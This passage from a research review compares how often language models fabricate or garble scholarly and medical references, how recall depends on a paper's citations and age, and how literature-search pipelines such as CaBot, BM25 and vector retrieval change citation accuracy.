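| GPT-5 | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% |
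| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 75.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. With both settings combined, DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models overall, reached 97.2% in digital libraries. Grok 4 Fast reached 100% in artificial intelligence, apparently because it pieced most of its titles together from the example papers in the prompt. Its result may reflect how it handled this prompt more than what it had learned.

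GPT-5 did much worse here than GPT-5-mini did in Naser's audit. The instructions probably explain more of the gap than the difference between the models, since it would be odd if the smaller one could recall the literature that much better. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident about, and GPT-5-mini gave few references. Xu and colleagues demanded a full list, so a model that could recall six suitable papers had to come up with at least four more. They describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use.

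### Three chatbots on neurocritical care

The best recent medical count, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026), covers only 300 references. Seifi and Seyfi tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on 10 March 2026 through their paid web interfaces, with search disabled. They chose ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and related emergencies, such as high pressure inside the skull or prolonged seizures. For each topic, they asked each model once for exactly ten papers from 2020 or later and told it not to fabricate any. Two specialists checked every reference without knowing which model had produced it.

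Unlike most studies, this one reports enough to separate fabricated references from real papers cited with wrong details. Each model gave 100 references, so the counts are also percentages.

| Model, March 2026, no search | Fully correct | Minor error | Major error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 | 31 | 25 | 17 | 27 |
| Grok-4 | 27 | 7 | 16 | 50 |

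A minor error is a slip such as a wrong page number or a misspelled author name, while a major error is a wrong title, author, journal or year. Counting errors of any kind, 69% of GPT-5.3's references and 73% of Grok-4's were faulty. More than half of GPT-5.3's faulty references pointed to real papers, and a reader could often have corrected them, but most of Grok-4's could not be corrected because the papers did not exist.

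The gap between 27% and 50% is uncertain because the references came in batches of ten from single answers, and references within an answer tend to be good or bad together. Once Seifi and Seyfi allowed for this, the difference was not statistically significant. Grok-4 made no errors on high pressure in the skull but fabricated nine out of ten references on monitoring the injured brain with several instruments at once, so its overall rate could have been very different with ten other topics. DeepSeek's advantage over both other models was statistically significant, and it fits the low rates for DeepSeek-V3.1 in the computer science test.

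GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 also gave identifiers less often for fabricated references. Across the three models, 54% of fabricated references had no DOI or PMID, compared with 26% of references to real papers. The models may have had some internal sign of uncertainty that led them to omit the identifier but still give the reference.

In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* (October 2026), Jones, Olsen and colleagues had six free chatbots write reviews of four eye-surgery topics between March and June 2025. They classified 93% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's references as fictitious, but they counted any reference with an incorrect part, even a wrong page number. By that standard, more than two thirds of GPT-5.3's neurocritical care references would be fictitious, instead of 27%. The paper's grading scale defines "fictitious" differently, as having a DOI or PMID that is dead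 or leads to an unrelated article.

### Why finding the paper and avoiding fabrication are different abilities

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested in both CPC-Bench and GhostCite. Gemini did better in the first and Claude in the second. In the first version of CPC-Bench, Gemini found the target 49% of the time and Claude 16%. In GhostCite's computer science test without search, nearly 60% of Gemini's references had no matching title, compared with 21% of Claude's. The subjects and prompts differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but neither result could have been predicted from the other.

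To find the target, a model has to connect a specific statement with a specific paper, but nine bad suggestions alongside the right one don't lower its score. It can avoid fabrication by naming only papers that exist, or none at all. Suppose a model answers the gastrinoma claim with ten well-known papers on Zollinger-Ellison syndrome, all real and with correct details, but omits the 2006 paper that introduced the threshold. Its fabrication rate is zero, but it gets no credit on CPC-Bench for this claim.

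The requests also differ in difficulty. Seifi and Seyfi asked for papers on a topic, so any real, recent paper about high pressure in the skull would do, and every accurate reference they got was on topic. A model can answer such a request with the papers it has learned best. For a clinical claim, there may be only a handful of suitable papers, or one. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore probably find the paper behind a given claim much less than 77% of the time.

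Both abilities matter to someone who needs a source for a claim, but none of the tests above measures them together. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) comes closer. It gives the models passages of biomedical text, asks for references, and checks whether each model invents a paper, declines, or names a real paper with wrong details. Overall, it finds that the models are still unreliable at this task.

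### Model size, newer versions and medical training

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same family. In Naser's audit, Llama 4 Maverick had fewer unmatched references than the smaller Llama 4 Scout (33.5% against 49.4%), and GPT-5-mini had fewer than GPT-5-nano. Both differences remain under the looser cutoff. In the first version of CPC-Bench, o3 scored 32% and the smaller o4-mini scored 25%. Several of the worst results in the computer science test also came from small models. Small models may have less room to store titles, as Kalai and Vempala suggested, which would explain the difference.

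Across families, size is a weak guide. Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, found the target for only 14% of the claims in CPC-Bench.

Newer models don't always give more accurate references. GPT-4 fabricated far fewer than GPT-3.5, and in Naser's audit GPT-5-mini had fewer unmatched references than GPT-4o-mini (11.4% against 45.3%, or 9.3% against 16.7% at the looser cutoff). But Claude Haiku 4.5 had more unmatched references than Claude 3.5 Haiku (56.8% against 48.8%). That gap shrinks to under four percentage points at the looser cutoff, so much of the apparent decline may come from wrong details. Naser suggests that changes in training data or safety training could be responsible, or that Anthropic never measured this ability, but says the data can't show which explanation is right.

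Comparing model generations across studies is even riskier. GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its references in 2023 and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% in March 2026, but the later test required ten recent papers per topic in a narrow specialty, while the earlier one covered 42 topics from many disciplines, so the two numbers don't show that models got worse. GPT-5.3 is among the newest models in any of these counts, and Naser left out the largest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. The rates may be too pessimistic for the leading models of late 2026, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

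There is very little evidence on how medical fine-tuning, which means further training of a general model on medical text, affects references given from memory. None of the fabrication studies compares a medically tuned model with the general model it came from. The first version of the CPC-Bench paper argued that a model's scale mattered more than medical fine-tuning, but it based this on diagnosis scores, and the revision leaves the argument out. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, gave 24 correct references out of 24 in the ophthalmology study, but Jones and colleagues attribute its accuracy to its reliance on verified sources, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of medical training on recall.

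## How accuracy from memory changes with publication date and prominence

Models recall some papers far better than others, partly because of the papers' age. Both versions of the CPC-Bench paper report that accuracy was lower for target references published before 1990 or after 2020. Buckley and colleagues give no percentages for this result in the text and don't say which models it covers. Their comparison includes CaBot, which lets o3 search a database. If the result includes CaBot, gaps in that database could account for some of the difference.

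### Recent papers and old papers

The training cutoff explains only part of the decline after 2020. Buckley and colleagues put o3's cutoff at the end of May 2024, and the cases in CPC-Bench run to February 2025, so only papers from the last nine months were too new to be in its training text. Papers from 2021 to 2023 were old enough to be included. A more likely reason for the decline in those years is that the papers had had little time to gather citations, so the training text mentioned them less often.

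Papers from before 1990 have had decades to gather citations, but much of the early discussion of them appeared only in print, and many have no abstract in the databases. The older papers that get cited may also be a different mix from the newer ones. When a physician in 2010 cites a paper from 1975, it may be a classic or one of the few reports of a similar patient, which hardly anyone else has cited.

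A paper's age and prominence are linked, so plotting accuracy by publication year can't separate their effects. A study that compares well-known and obscure papers of the same age can separate them better.

### Citation counts and correct recall

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, made such a comparison with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all without search. They chose 9,108 papers, including 1,230 in medicine, from a random collection of 1.92 million published up to 2019. The chosen papers covered eight fields and thirteen levels of citation. They gave each model a paper's title and year and asked for the authors.

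| Citations | Share of the full collection | Wrong names among the authors given (average of three models) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| 17–32 | 12.9% | 94.2% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 85.5% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% |
| 2,049–4,096 | under 0.1% | 48.2% |
| Over 4,096 | under 0.1% | 23.9% |

Nearly 79% of the papers in the collection have fewer than 33 citations, so for a typical paper these models got almost every author wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an error of 17% for the most cited papers on a measure that also counts missing authors, compared with 36% for the other two models.

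The pattern held when Zhong and colleagues controlled for publication year, field, number of authors and title length. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. Prominence therefore matters among papers of the same age. The study includes no papers from after 2019, so it can't show how much harder the newest papers are to recall accurately.

The error rates are probably higher than a user would see, since the prompt gave the models no way to decline. But finding a reference for a clinical claim is harder than the task these models had, because the user doesn't have the title. Citation counts are also only a proxy for how often the training text mentions a paper. To check this proxy, Zhong and colleagues searched a public training collection for each paper's title together with its first author. They found an average of 0.02 matches for papers with up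 to two citations and 661 for those with more than 4,096, although the search missed mentions with different capitalization.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could recognize authors it couldn't recall. When choosing among four author lists, it scored 79% on the least cited papers, adjusted for guessing. They conclude that models store more than they can retrieve. But a model could also pick the right list by associating researchers with the topic. In a harder version, the wrong lists contained a real collaborator of the first author, and the score fell but stayed well above chance.

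*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) puts the threshold for reliable recall much lower, with nearly word-for-word recall above about 1,000 citations. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 58% of author names were still wrong for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations. The results probably differ because Niimi studied papers that the model recommended, which can be the ones it recalls best, while Zhong and colleagues picked theirs at random. Full author lists are also harder to recall than titles.

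Models recall some parts of a reference more accurately when the paper is well known. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose with citation count for titles (a correlation of 0.60) and first authors (0.50), but not for years (0.04). Even for papers with more than 10,000 citations, errors remained in the volume, issue and year. The sample was small (about 65 references, judging by the reported p-value), but the result makes sense because other authors often mention a famous paper's title and first author in their text, and rarely its volume number.

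### Topics with few papers

The amount written about a topic has a similar effect. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health topics that differed in how well known and well studied they were. According to Naser's account, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder. A model's overall fabrication rate for mental health would therefore depend heavily on which disorders the researchers picked.

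Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to turn this into a formula. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether its details matched a real work and whether it was relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of about 0.81 on a topic with a million works and 0.40 on one with a hundred. It also implies that a model needs to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, so other differences between models and topics matter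 too.

Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. A paper with 806 citations is still very well known by the standards of most medical specialties.

The study includes several models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81 overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works on the topic, although it scored 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). The strongest models may have largely overcome the problem for moderately rare topics, but they could still fail on a rare disease with a few dozen papers.

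### Requests for recent papers

For the audit, Naser used separate prompts to ask ten models for the most important and influential papers on a topic ("seminal" works) and for the most significant recent advances, from 2020 to 2025. Of the references the models gave, 55.0% of those for seminal works and 74.1% of those for recent works matched no known work. Every model did worse on recent works, with gaps ranging from 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 (Llama 4 Scout).

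These two rates seem to exclude references that models picked from supplied lists, but the statistical test reported with them seems to include those references. The test's values are what one would expect from all 69,557 references in the audit with a gap of about 11 points, assuming the two groups were equal in size. Every model shows the effect in the same direction, so the direction is secure, but the denominator for the 19-point gap needs to be clearer before anyone relies on that figure.

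The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training cutoff, because some papers from 2020 to 2025 came out after a given model's cutoff and others came out before it but had few citations.

*Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't show whether new papers are harder to recall, though its result seems to contradict Naser's. The researchers gave five chatbots the abstracts of 40 medical articles from 2024 and 2025 and asked for ten key references related to each. Accuracy had no association with the publication year of those 40 articles, but the chatbots could answer with papers from any decade. The 40 articles were also published at most 19 months apart.

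### Famous papers and free papers

The real papers that models name tend to be highly cited. In Naser's audit, the median citation count of the matched works ranged from 359 (Kimi K2.5) to 1,133 (GPT-5-nano), while typical medians in the four fields were between 50 and 100. Open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, made up between 77% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 92% (GPT-5-mini) of the matched works, compared with 50% to 55% of the whole literature by Naser's estimate.

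The matched works from the two GPT-5 models had the highest citation counts and open-access shares. Naser suggests that the more accurate models draw more heavily on open-access text, but the supplied lists could also explain the pattern. These two models gave the fewest references from memory, so their matched works may be mostly papers from the lists. Smith and colleagues supplied no lists and still found that models mainly recall highly cited papers, so that bias looks real. The evidence for a separate open-access bias is weaker, because highly cited papers may be more likely to have a free copy. A fairer baseline would be the open-access share among papers with similar citation counts.

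The danger with clinical claims is that a model will cite a famous paper on the subject that doesn't support the claim, when the evidence is in a less famous one.

### Superseded medical knowledge

A model can also cite a real paper that later evidence has superseded. A 2011 systematic review of long-term antibiotics for children with recurrent urinary infections concluded that large trials were needed to find out whether the treatment worked. The 2019 update, with the same first author, concluded that antibiotics may reduce repeat infections, though the benefit may be small. If a model cites the 2011 version for the claim that the evidence is insufficient, the reference is real and supports the claim, but the claim is out of date.

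Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, wrote 16,501 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organization that surveys the evidence on medical questions and updates many of its reviews. They asked eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 to say, without search, whether the evidence supported a medical claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They compared scores by publication year for five of the models, and the average was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. According to the paper, all the training cutoffs were in 2023, which could explain lower scores for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2017 to 2022. The public training text of one model, OLMo 2, contained more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones, which fits the idea that new findings take years to spread through the web.

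On the 512 questions where a later review had changed the verdict, the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models relied on old reviews. The fall in scores by year is more persuasive, as is the finding that models often justified wrong answers by referring to old reviews. Two of the models had further training on PubMed abstracts, which included the reviews behind the test, but still gave the outdated verdict 37% of the time, so having the newer review in the training text was evidently not enough to prevent the error.

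Invented references and outdated ones need different checks. A database search will usually show that a 2025 trial invented by the model does not exist. The same search will confirm that the 2011 antibiotics review is real, and only a search for later evidence will show that it is out of date.

### A 2026 trial, a 2005 landmark paper and a 1975 case report

A model working from memory probably can't correctly cite the results of a trial published in 2026. The results may have come out after the training cutoff, and even if they didn't, few documents in the training text would mention them. The training text may also include the trial's protocol, published years earlier, and the name and design given there would help the model produce a convincing but invented reference for the results. For claims that rest on such a trial, the user should turn on search and treat any 2026 reference given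 without it as unconfirmed.

A landmark paper from 2005 is close to the best case for recall from memory. If it has thousands of citations, a good model will probably get the title and first author right. The user still needs to check the year, volume and pages, and whether twenty years of later research has changed the conclusion. They should also check that the paper is the source of the claim, since a model is likely to suggest a landmark paper for many claims in that paper's field.

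A model will probably fail to recall a case report from 1975 correctly. Most case reports attract few citations, and the models in Zhong and colleagues' study got nearly all the author names wrong for such papers, even when given the title. The exception is a report that first described a disease, because later authors may have cited it for fifty years. For an ordinary case report, a recent review of the condition is a better place to look, since it may cite the report.

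## Adding a literature search: how it works and what it changes

A literature search can make up for gaps in a model's memory only if the software finds the right paper among millions and the model then recognizes it. CaBot, which Buckley and colleagues built around o3, is a good example because they describe its search in detail and report scores with and without the search.

### How CaBot finds a paper

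Buckley and colleagues first built an index, the collection that the software searches. They copied OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, and for the first version kept only papers from 204 clinical journals with an impact factor of at least 10. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations each of its recent papers gets per year. This left about 3.5 million papers, fewer than half of which had an abstract to search.

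They then ran each abstract through text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI program that turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called a vector or an embedding. OpenAI trained the program to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The vector for an abstract about secretin testing should be close to those for other abstracts about gastrinomas and far from the vector for one about hip fractures.

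To search, o3 writes a query such as "gastrin increase after secretin in gastrinoma". The same program turns the query into a vector, and the database ranks abstracts by their Euclidean distance from it, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions:

d(q, a) = √[(q₁ − a₁)² + (q₂ − a₂)² + … + (qₙ − aₙ)²]

If each vector had only two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.28 away from an abstract at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.89 away from one at (1, 0), so the first abstract would rank higher. Many systems use the angle between vectors instead of the distance. OpenAI's vectors all have length 1, so both measures give the same ranking.

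Measuring the query's distance to all 1.6 million abstracts would be slow, so CaBot uses approximate nearest-neighbour search. The database sorts the vectors into groups in advance and compares the query only with vectors in the groups whose centres are closest to it. If there were 1,000 equal groups and the database searched ten, it would check 1% of the abstracts. This is faster, but it can miss a close match in a group it skipped.

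Each search returns five papers. The model reads them and either writes another query or gives its answer. In the revised test of references, the model could search up to five times, so it saw at most 25 papers before naming ten.

### Keyword search or vector search

PubMed and many other databases match words instead of vectors. The standard method, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long documents get a penalty because they contain more words of every kind (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*).

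Keyword search can miss a paper that uses different terms from the query, such as "Zollinger-Ellison syndrome" instead of "gastrinoma". Vector search handles synonyms better but may return a paper on a similar but different subject. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for evidence supporting a statement about chlorotoxin that returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. Vector search would probably also place the two parts of the 2006 gastrin study close together, since they share most of their vocabulary.

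When Wang and colleagues used BM25, a keyword search method, to find citations, the citations fully supported 78% of a model's statements, compared with 66% for MedCPT, a vector method trained on PubMed searches. Using MedCPT to reorder a long list of BM25 results worked slightly better than using BM25 alone.

Another way to combine the two is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a paper 1/(60 + r) points for ranking r-th on a list and adds its points from both lists. A paper ranked third by both methods gets 2/63, or 0.0317 points, which puts it ahead of a paper ranked first by one and tenth by the other, with 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. In Wang and colleagues' test, reciprocal rank fusion did slightly worse than BM25 alone, probably because it brought back some of the near misses from vector search.

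### One search or several

The wording of the query also matters. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saqlain (2026) gave two small Google models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) 100 biomedical claims and access to PubMed. The models had to say whether the literature supported each claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. For 64 of the claims, the test set lists at least one abstract that supports or contradicts the claim.

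When software sent the claim itself to PubMed as a single query, it found such an abstract for only 6% of the 64 claims. When the models wrote their own queries, they found one for 19% to 20%. They typically cut the claim down to a few key terms, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and could correct misspellings that would have made a literal search fail. These figures cover only the abstracts in the test set and leave out other papers that would have served equally well.

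The models could search four times per claim but averaged fewer than two searches, and they often answered after the first. They may have missed some papers as a result, because later searches can use what earlier ones found. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) gives an example from patient records. In the first round, the model found that a patient took a blood thinner and had a brain scan pending, so it requested the scan report, which showed a large bleed. A version that had to send all its queries at once did not retrieve the report and recommended the blood thinner. Overall, searching in rounds raised scores by 1.4 to 6.1 points compared with sending a single batch of queries.

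More rounds also take longer. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), allowing up to three rounds improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over one round, but when the system used all three, the time per question rose from about 16 seconds to 48.

### CPC-Bench scores with search

Both versions of the CPC-Bench paper include a comparison of one model with and without search.

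| Version and model | Top-10 accuracy, no search | Top-10 accuracy, with search |
|---|---|---|
| First version (1,076 claims), o4-mini | 25% | 47% |
| First version, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | Not reported |
| Revision (659 claims), o3 | 27% | 54% (within CaBot) |
| Revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | Not reported |

Search roughly doubled the score each time. o4-mini with search did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. A stronger model's recall can evidently make up for much of what a weaker model gains from search. In the revision, however, o3 with search scored ten points higher than Gemini.

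Neither version shows what Gemini would score with the same search tool. It could do considerably better than either result, because memory and search probably fail on different papers. Memory tends to fail on obscure papers, while CaBot's search can't find any paper without an abstract in the index, even a famous one. If the failures were independent, Gemini's list and CaBot's list together would contain the target for 74% of claims (1 − 0.56 × 0.46), although the user would have twenty suggestions to check. The true figure is likely to be lower because some claims are hard for both.

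In the revision, CaBot's index included every journal in the test, so the search never failed because a journal was missing. Other systems may also lack this advantage. The first version's impact-factor rule would exclude the 2006 gastrin paper, because *Medicine* is far below the cutoff.

### Where the right paper gets lost

A system that relies on search can fail to deliver the right reference at four stages:

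- The paper is not in the index.
- The paper is in the index, but no search returns it.
- A search returns the paper, but the model doesn't choose it.
- The model chooses the paper but describes it wrongly.

The table follows 1,000 hypothetical claims through these stages. The last column shows how many correct references the system would give if that stage never failed and the others stayed the same.

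| Stage | Success rate | Claims left | Correct references if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the index | 80% | 800 | 570 |
| Returned by a search | 75% | 600 | 608 |
| Chosen by the model | 80% | 480 | 570 |
| Described correctly | 95% | 456 | 480 |

No stage does badly, yet the system gives a correct reference for fewer than half the claims. A better model could improve the queries and the choice of papers, but it could cite a paper missing from the index only from memory. The last stage, writing out the reference details, is the easiest to fix because software can copy them from the database record.

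The CPC-Bench scores don't show how many targets CaBot lost at each stage, and few studies of such systems report losses by stage. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care from January 2024 to May 2026. Only 47 tested the retrieval step separately.

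### The "Rethinking" study

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested the steps separately. They used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, answered each question with and without retrieval. For retrieval, the search model MedCPT searched PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls (a medical reference work), and the 16 passages that best matched the question were given to the model answering it. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the passages, references and answers.

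The experts called a passage relevant if it supported, at least partly, a statement that a correct answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages met this standard. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. The search did worse on exam questions than on patients' questions, probably because exam questions contain long case histories that interfere with the search.

For the next step, evidence selection, Kim and colleagues report precision (the share of cited passages that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant passages that the model cited).

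| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| Recall | 0.486 | 0.275 |
| References from memory, out of all references | 10.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of those that could not be verified | 13.3% | 77.2% |

GPT-4o's precision of 0.412 means that it cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, though picking passages at random would give a precision of only about 0.22. A passage counts as relevant only if it supports one of the essential statements. It can support the sentence that cites it without doing so, so the other 59% of citations were not necessarily unsupported. Low recall is less worrying, because a model doesn't need to cite four passages that make the same point.

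The last two rows show that search doesn't stop a model from adding references from memory. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of all references that nobody could verify, which is about 1% for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama. A user of the Llama system could easily assume that every reference came from the search. Software can keep out references from memory by rejecting any that aren't among the retrieved documents.

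Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain, because it is a net change of 12 answers out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. In one case, Llama was asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and described her instead.

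These results come from a simple system that searches once, using the user's question as the query. Kim and colleagues then tried two changes on multiple-choice tests. They had the model draft an answer to use as the query, and they trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. Together, the changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points over the same model without retrieval, and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6. They made no real difference on three tests where GPT-4o already scored above 85%.

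### Attaching references to statements

An answer with several statements needs a reference for each, and a system can add them before, during or after writing. Wang and colleagues compared these options on yes-or-no biomedical questions that also required a written explanation.

In the simplest method, the model answers and cites from memory. Llama-3-8B couldn't do this reliably. GPT-4o gave well-formatted references, but all of them were from before 2018. A second method retrieves papers first and has the model cite them as it writes. A third has the model write its answer from memory and then searches PubMed for each statement. Wang and colleagues' own method, double-pass, combines the second and third. The model cites retrieved papers as it writes, and a new search for each statement then adds more references.

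They measured citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on BioASQ, a standard set of biomedical questions.

| Method | Correct answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, cite while writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
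| Write from memory, then search for each statement | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Double-pass | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Searching again for each statement made the biggest difference to the citations. The first search is for papers that answer the question, and these may not cover every sentence the model then writes. The second search is the same task as finding a reference for a clinical claim, so anyone with a single claim to support should search for that claim rather than its general topic.

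The third method, which adds references after the answer is written, had good citations but more wrong answers, because a search can find support for a statement that is true but irrelevant to the question, or for one that is wrong. Readers may also assume that the model based a well-supported sentence on the cited paper, when it wrote the sentence first and looked for a source later.

A language model graded the citations, which adds some uncertainty. The models considered as graders agreed only moderately with medical doctors at best (a kappa of up to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

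### When search barely improves the answers

Other studies find that retrieval does little to improve medical answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open-weight models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four document collections. Retrieval usually changed scores by one or two points. On multiple-choice questions, PubMed abstracts lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 82.8% to 80.9% and raised that of the 70B version from 86.4% to 86.9%. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, retrieved text hurt the performance of larger models more than that of small ones, probably because the larger models could already answer the questions without it and the extra text interfered.

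Some studies, however, found that retrieval helps. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a significant improvement from searching textbooks. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, giving models passages from a German surgical guideline cut invented content from 42% to 4%, while accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models. The questions came from the same guideline, so the test was close to the best case for retrieval.

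Researchers also disagree about why retrieval sometimes fails to help. Nourbakhsh and colleagues think the models use the evidence poorly. Saqlain blames the search, because the two Gemini models judged 79% to 86% of claims correctly when given the right abstracts, but only 62% when they had to find their own. Wang and colleagues saw a similar increase for Llama-3-8B, from 83% to 94%. Saqlain's explanation fits these results better, although such tests exaggerate the benefit of a perfect search because they take their correct answers from the same papers the models are given. Kim and colleagues found both poor searching and poor use of evidence in the same system.

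A search can still supply a source when it adds nothing to the answer, because a model can answer an exam question correctly without knowing where the fact came from. In Saqlain's test, letting the models search PubMed raised the accuracy of their verdicts only from 55% and 59% to 62%, which could be chance. The citations improved much more. From memory, the two models gave 335 PMIDs, of which 327 existed, but a grading model judged only three of those relevant to the claim. For example, one model cited a paper on children's eyeglasses for a claim about immune signalling. After a search, the grader judged 67% of the cited papers relevant.

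The figure for recall from memory is unusually bad because Saqlain asked for PMIDs alone. PubMed has assigned most of the numbers in its range, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper. A model that can recall a paper's title may be unable to recall its PMID, and the same models might have done much better if asked for titles. Search doesn't always improve references. In computer science, Xu and colleagues got mixed results when they gave models online search.

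### Missed papers and invented ones

If search removes most invented references, the remaining danger is that it misses relevant information. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* that missed information will limit clinical tools more than invented information will. They write mainly about patient records, where a tool might have to summarize years of notes before an appointment.

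They argue that users can catch false statements more easily than omissions. If a summary contains a false statement, a link to the original note lets the doctor check it. If the summary omits an important diagnosis, there is no link to follow. The search may have missed the diagnosis, or the model may have left it out after the search found it. Either way, the doctor would have to read the whole record to notice, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

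Omissions are also hard to measure. Calculating the share of relevant documents a system found requires knowing how many there are, and large collections have too many documents for people to judge them all. Researchers usually judge only the top results from several search systems, so a relevant document that every system missed isn't counted. Roberts and colleagues add that search technology has improved much more slowly than language models. In the first round of a 2020 contest to search the COVID-19 literature, a basic system from the 1960s won, though newer methods were clearly ahead by the third round.

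They acknowledge that no large study has measured the harm from omissions in clinical tools, and that models able to read more text at once will reduce the problem. Their evidence that people overlook omissions comes from interviews with eight clinicians. All eight raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

The argument applies only partly to references. Missing a single note about an allergy can harm a patient, but several papers can often support the same clinical claim, and it may not matter which one the search finds. A miss matters more when the missing paper contradicts the claim. If a search returns the 2006 gastrin study but misses the paper by Shah and colleagues on false positives, the user gets a good reference but doesn't learn that the test can give misleading results in patients with little stomach acid.

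*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for extending the argument. The researchers built a system that writes a PubMed query, fetches abstracts, discards irrelevant ones, summarizes the rest and combines the summaries. Ten headache specialists graded the results without knowing who or what had written them. The version that used Anthropic's Sonnet lost no points for fabricated citations. The specialists' main complaints about the AI summaries included missing key references and misread papers.

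Finding the right document is even harder for rare conditions. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested search methods on questions about unusual cases, and most methods ranked the right report first less than half the time. Giving the model several results helps. With five reports per question, GPT-5.2 did better than specialized medical models that received the correct report directly.

### Questions that the collection can't answer

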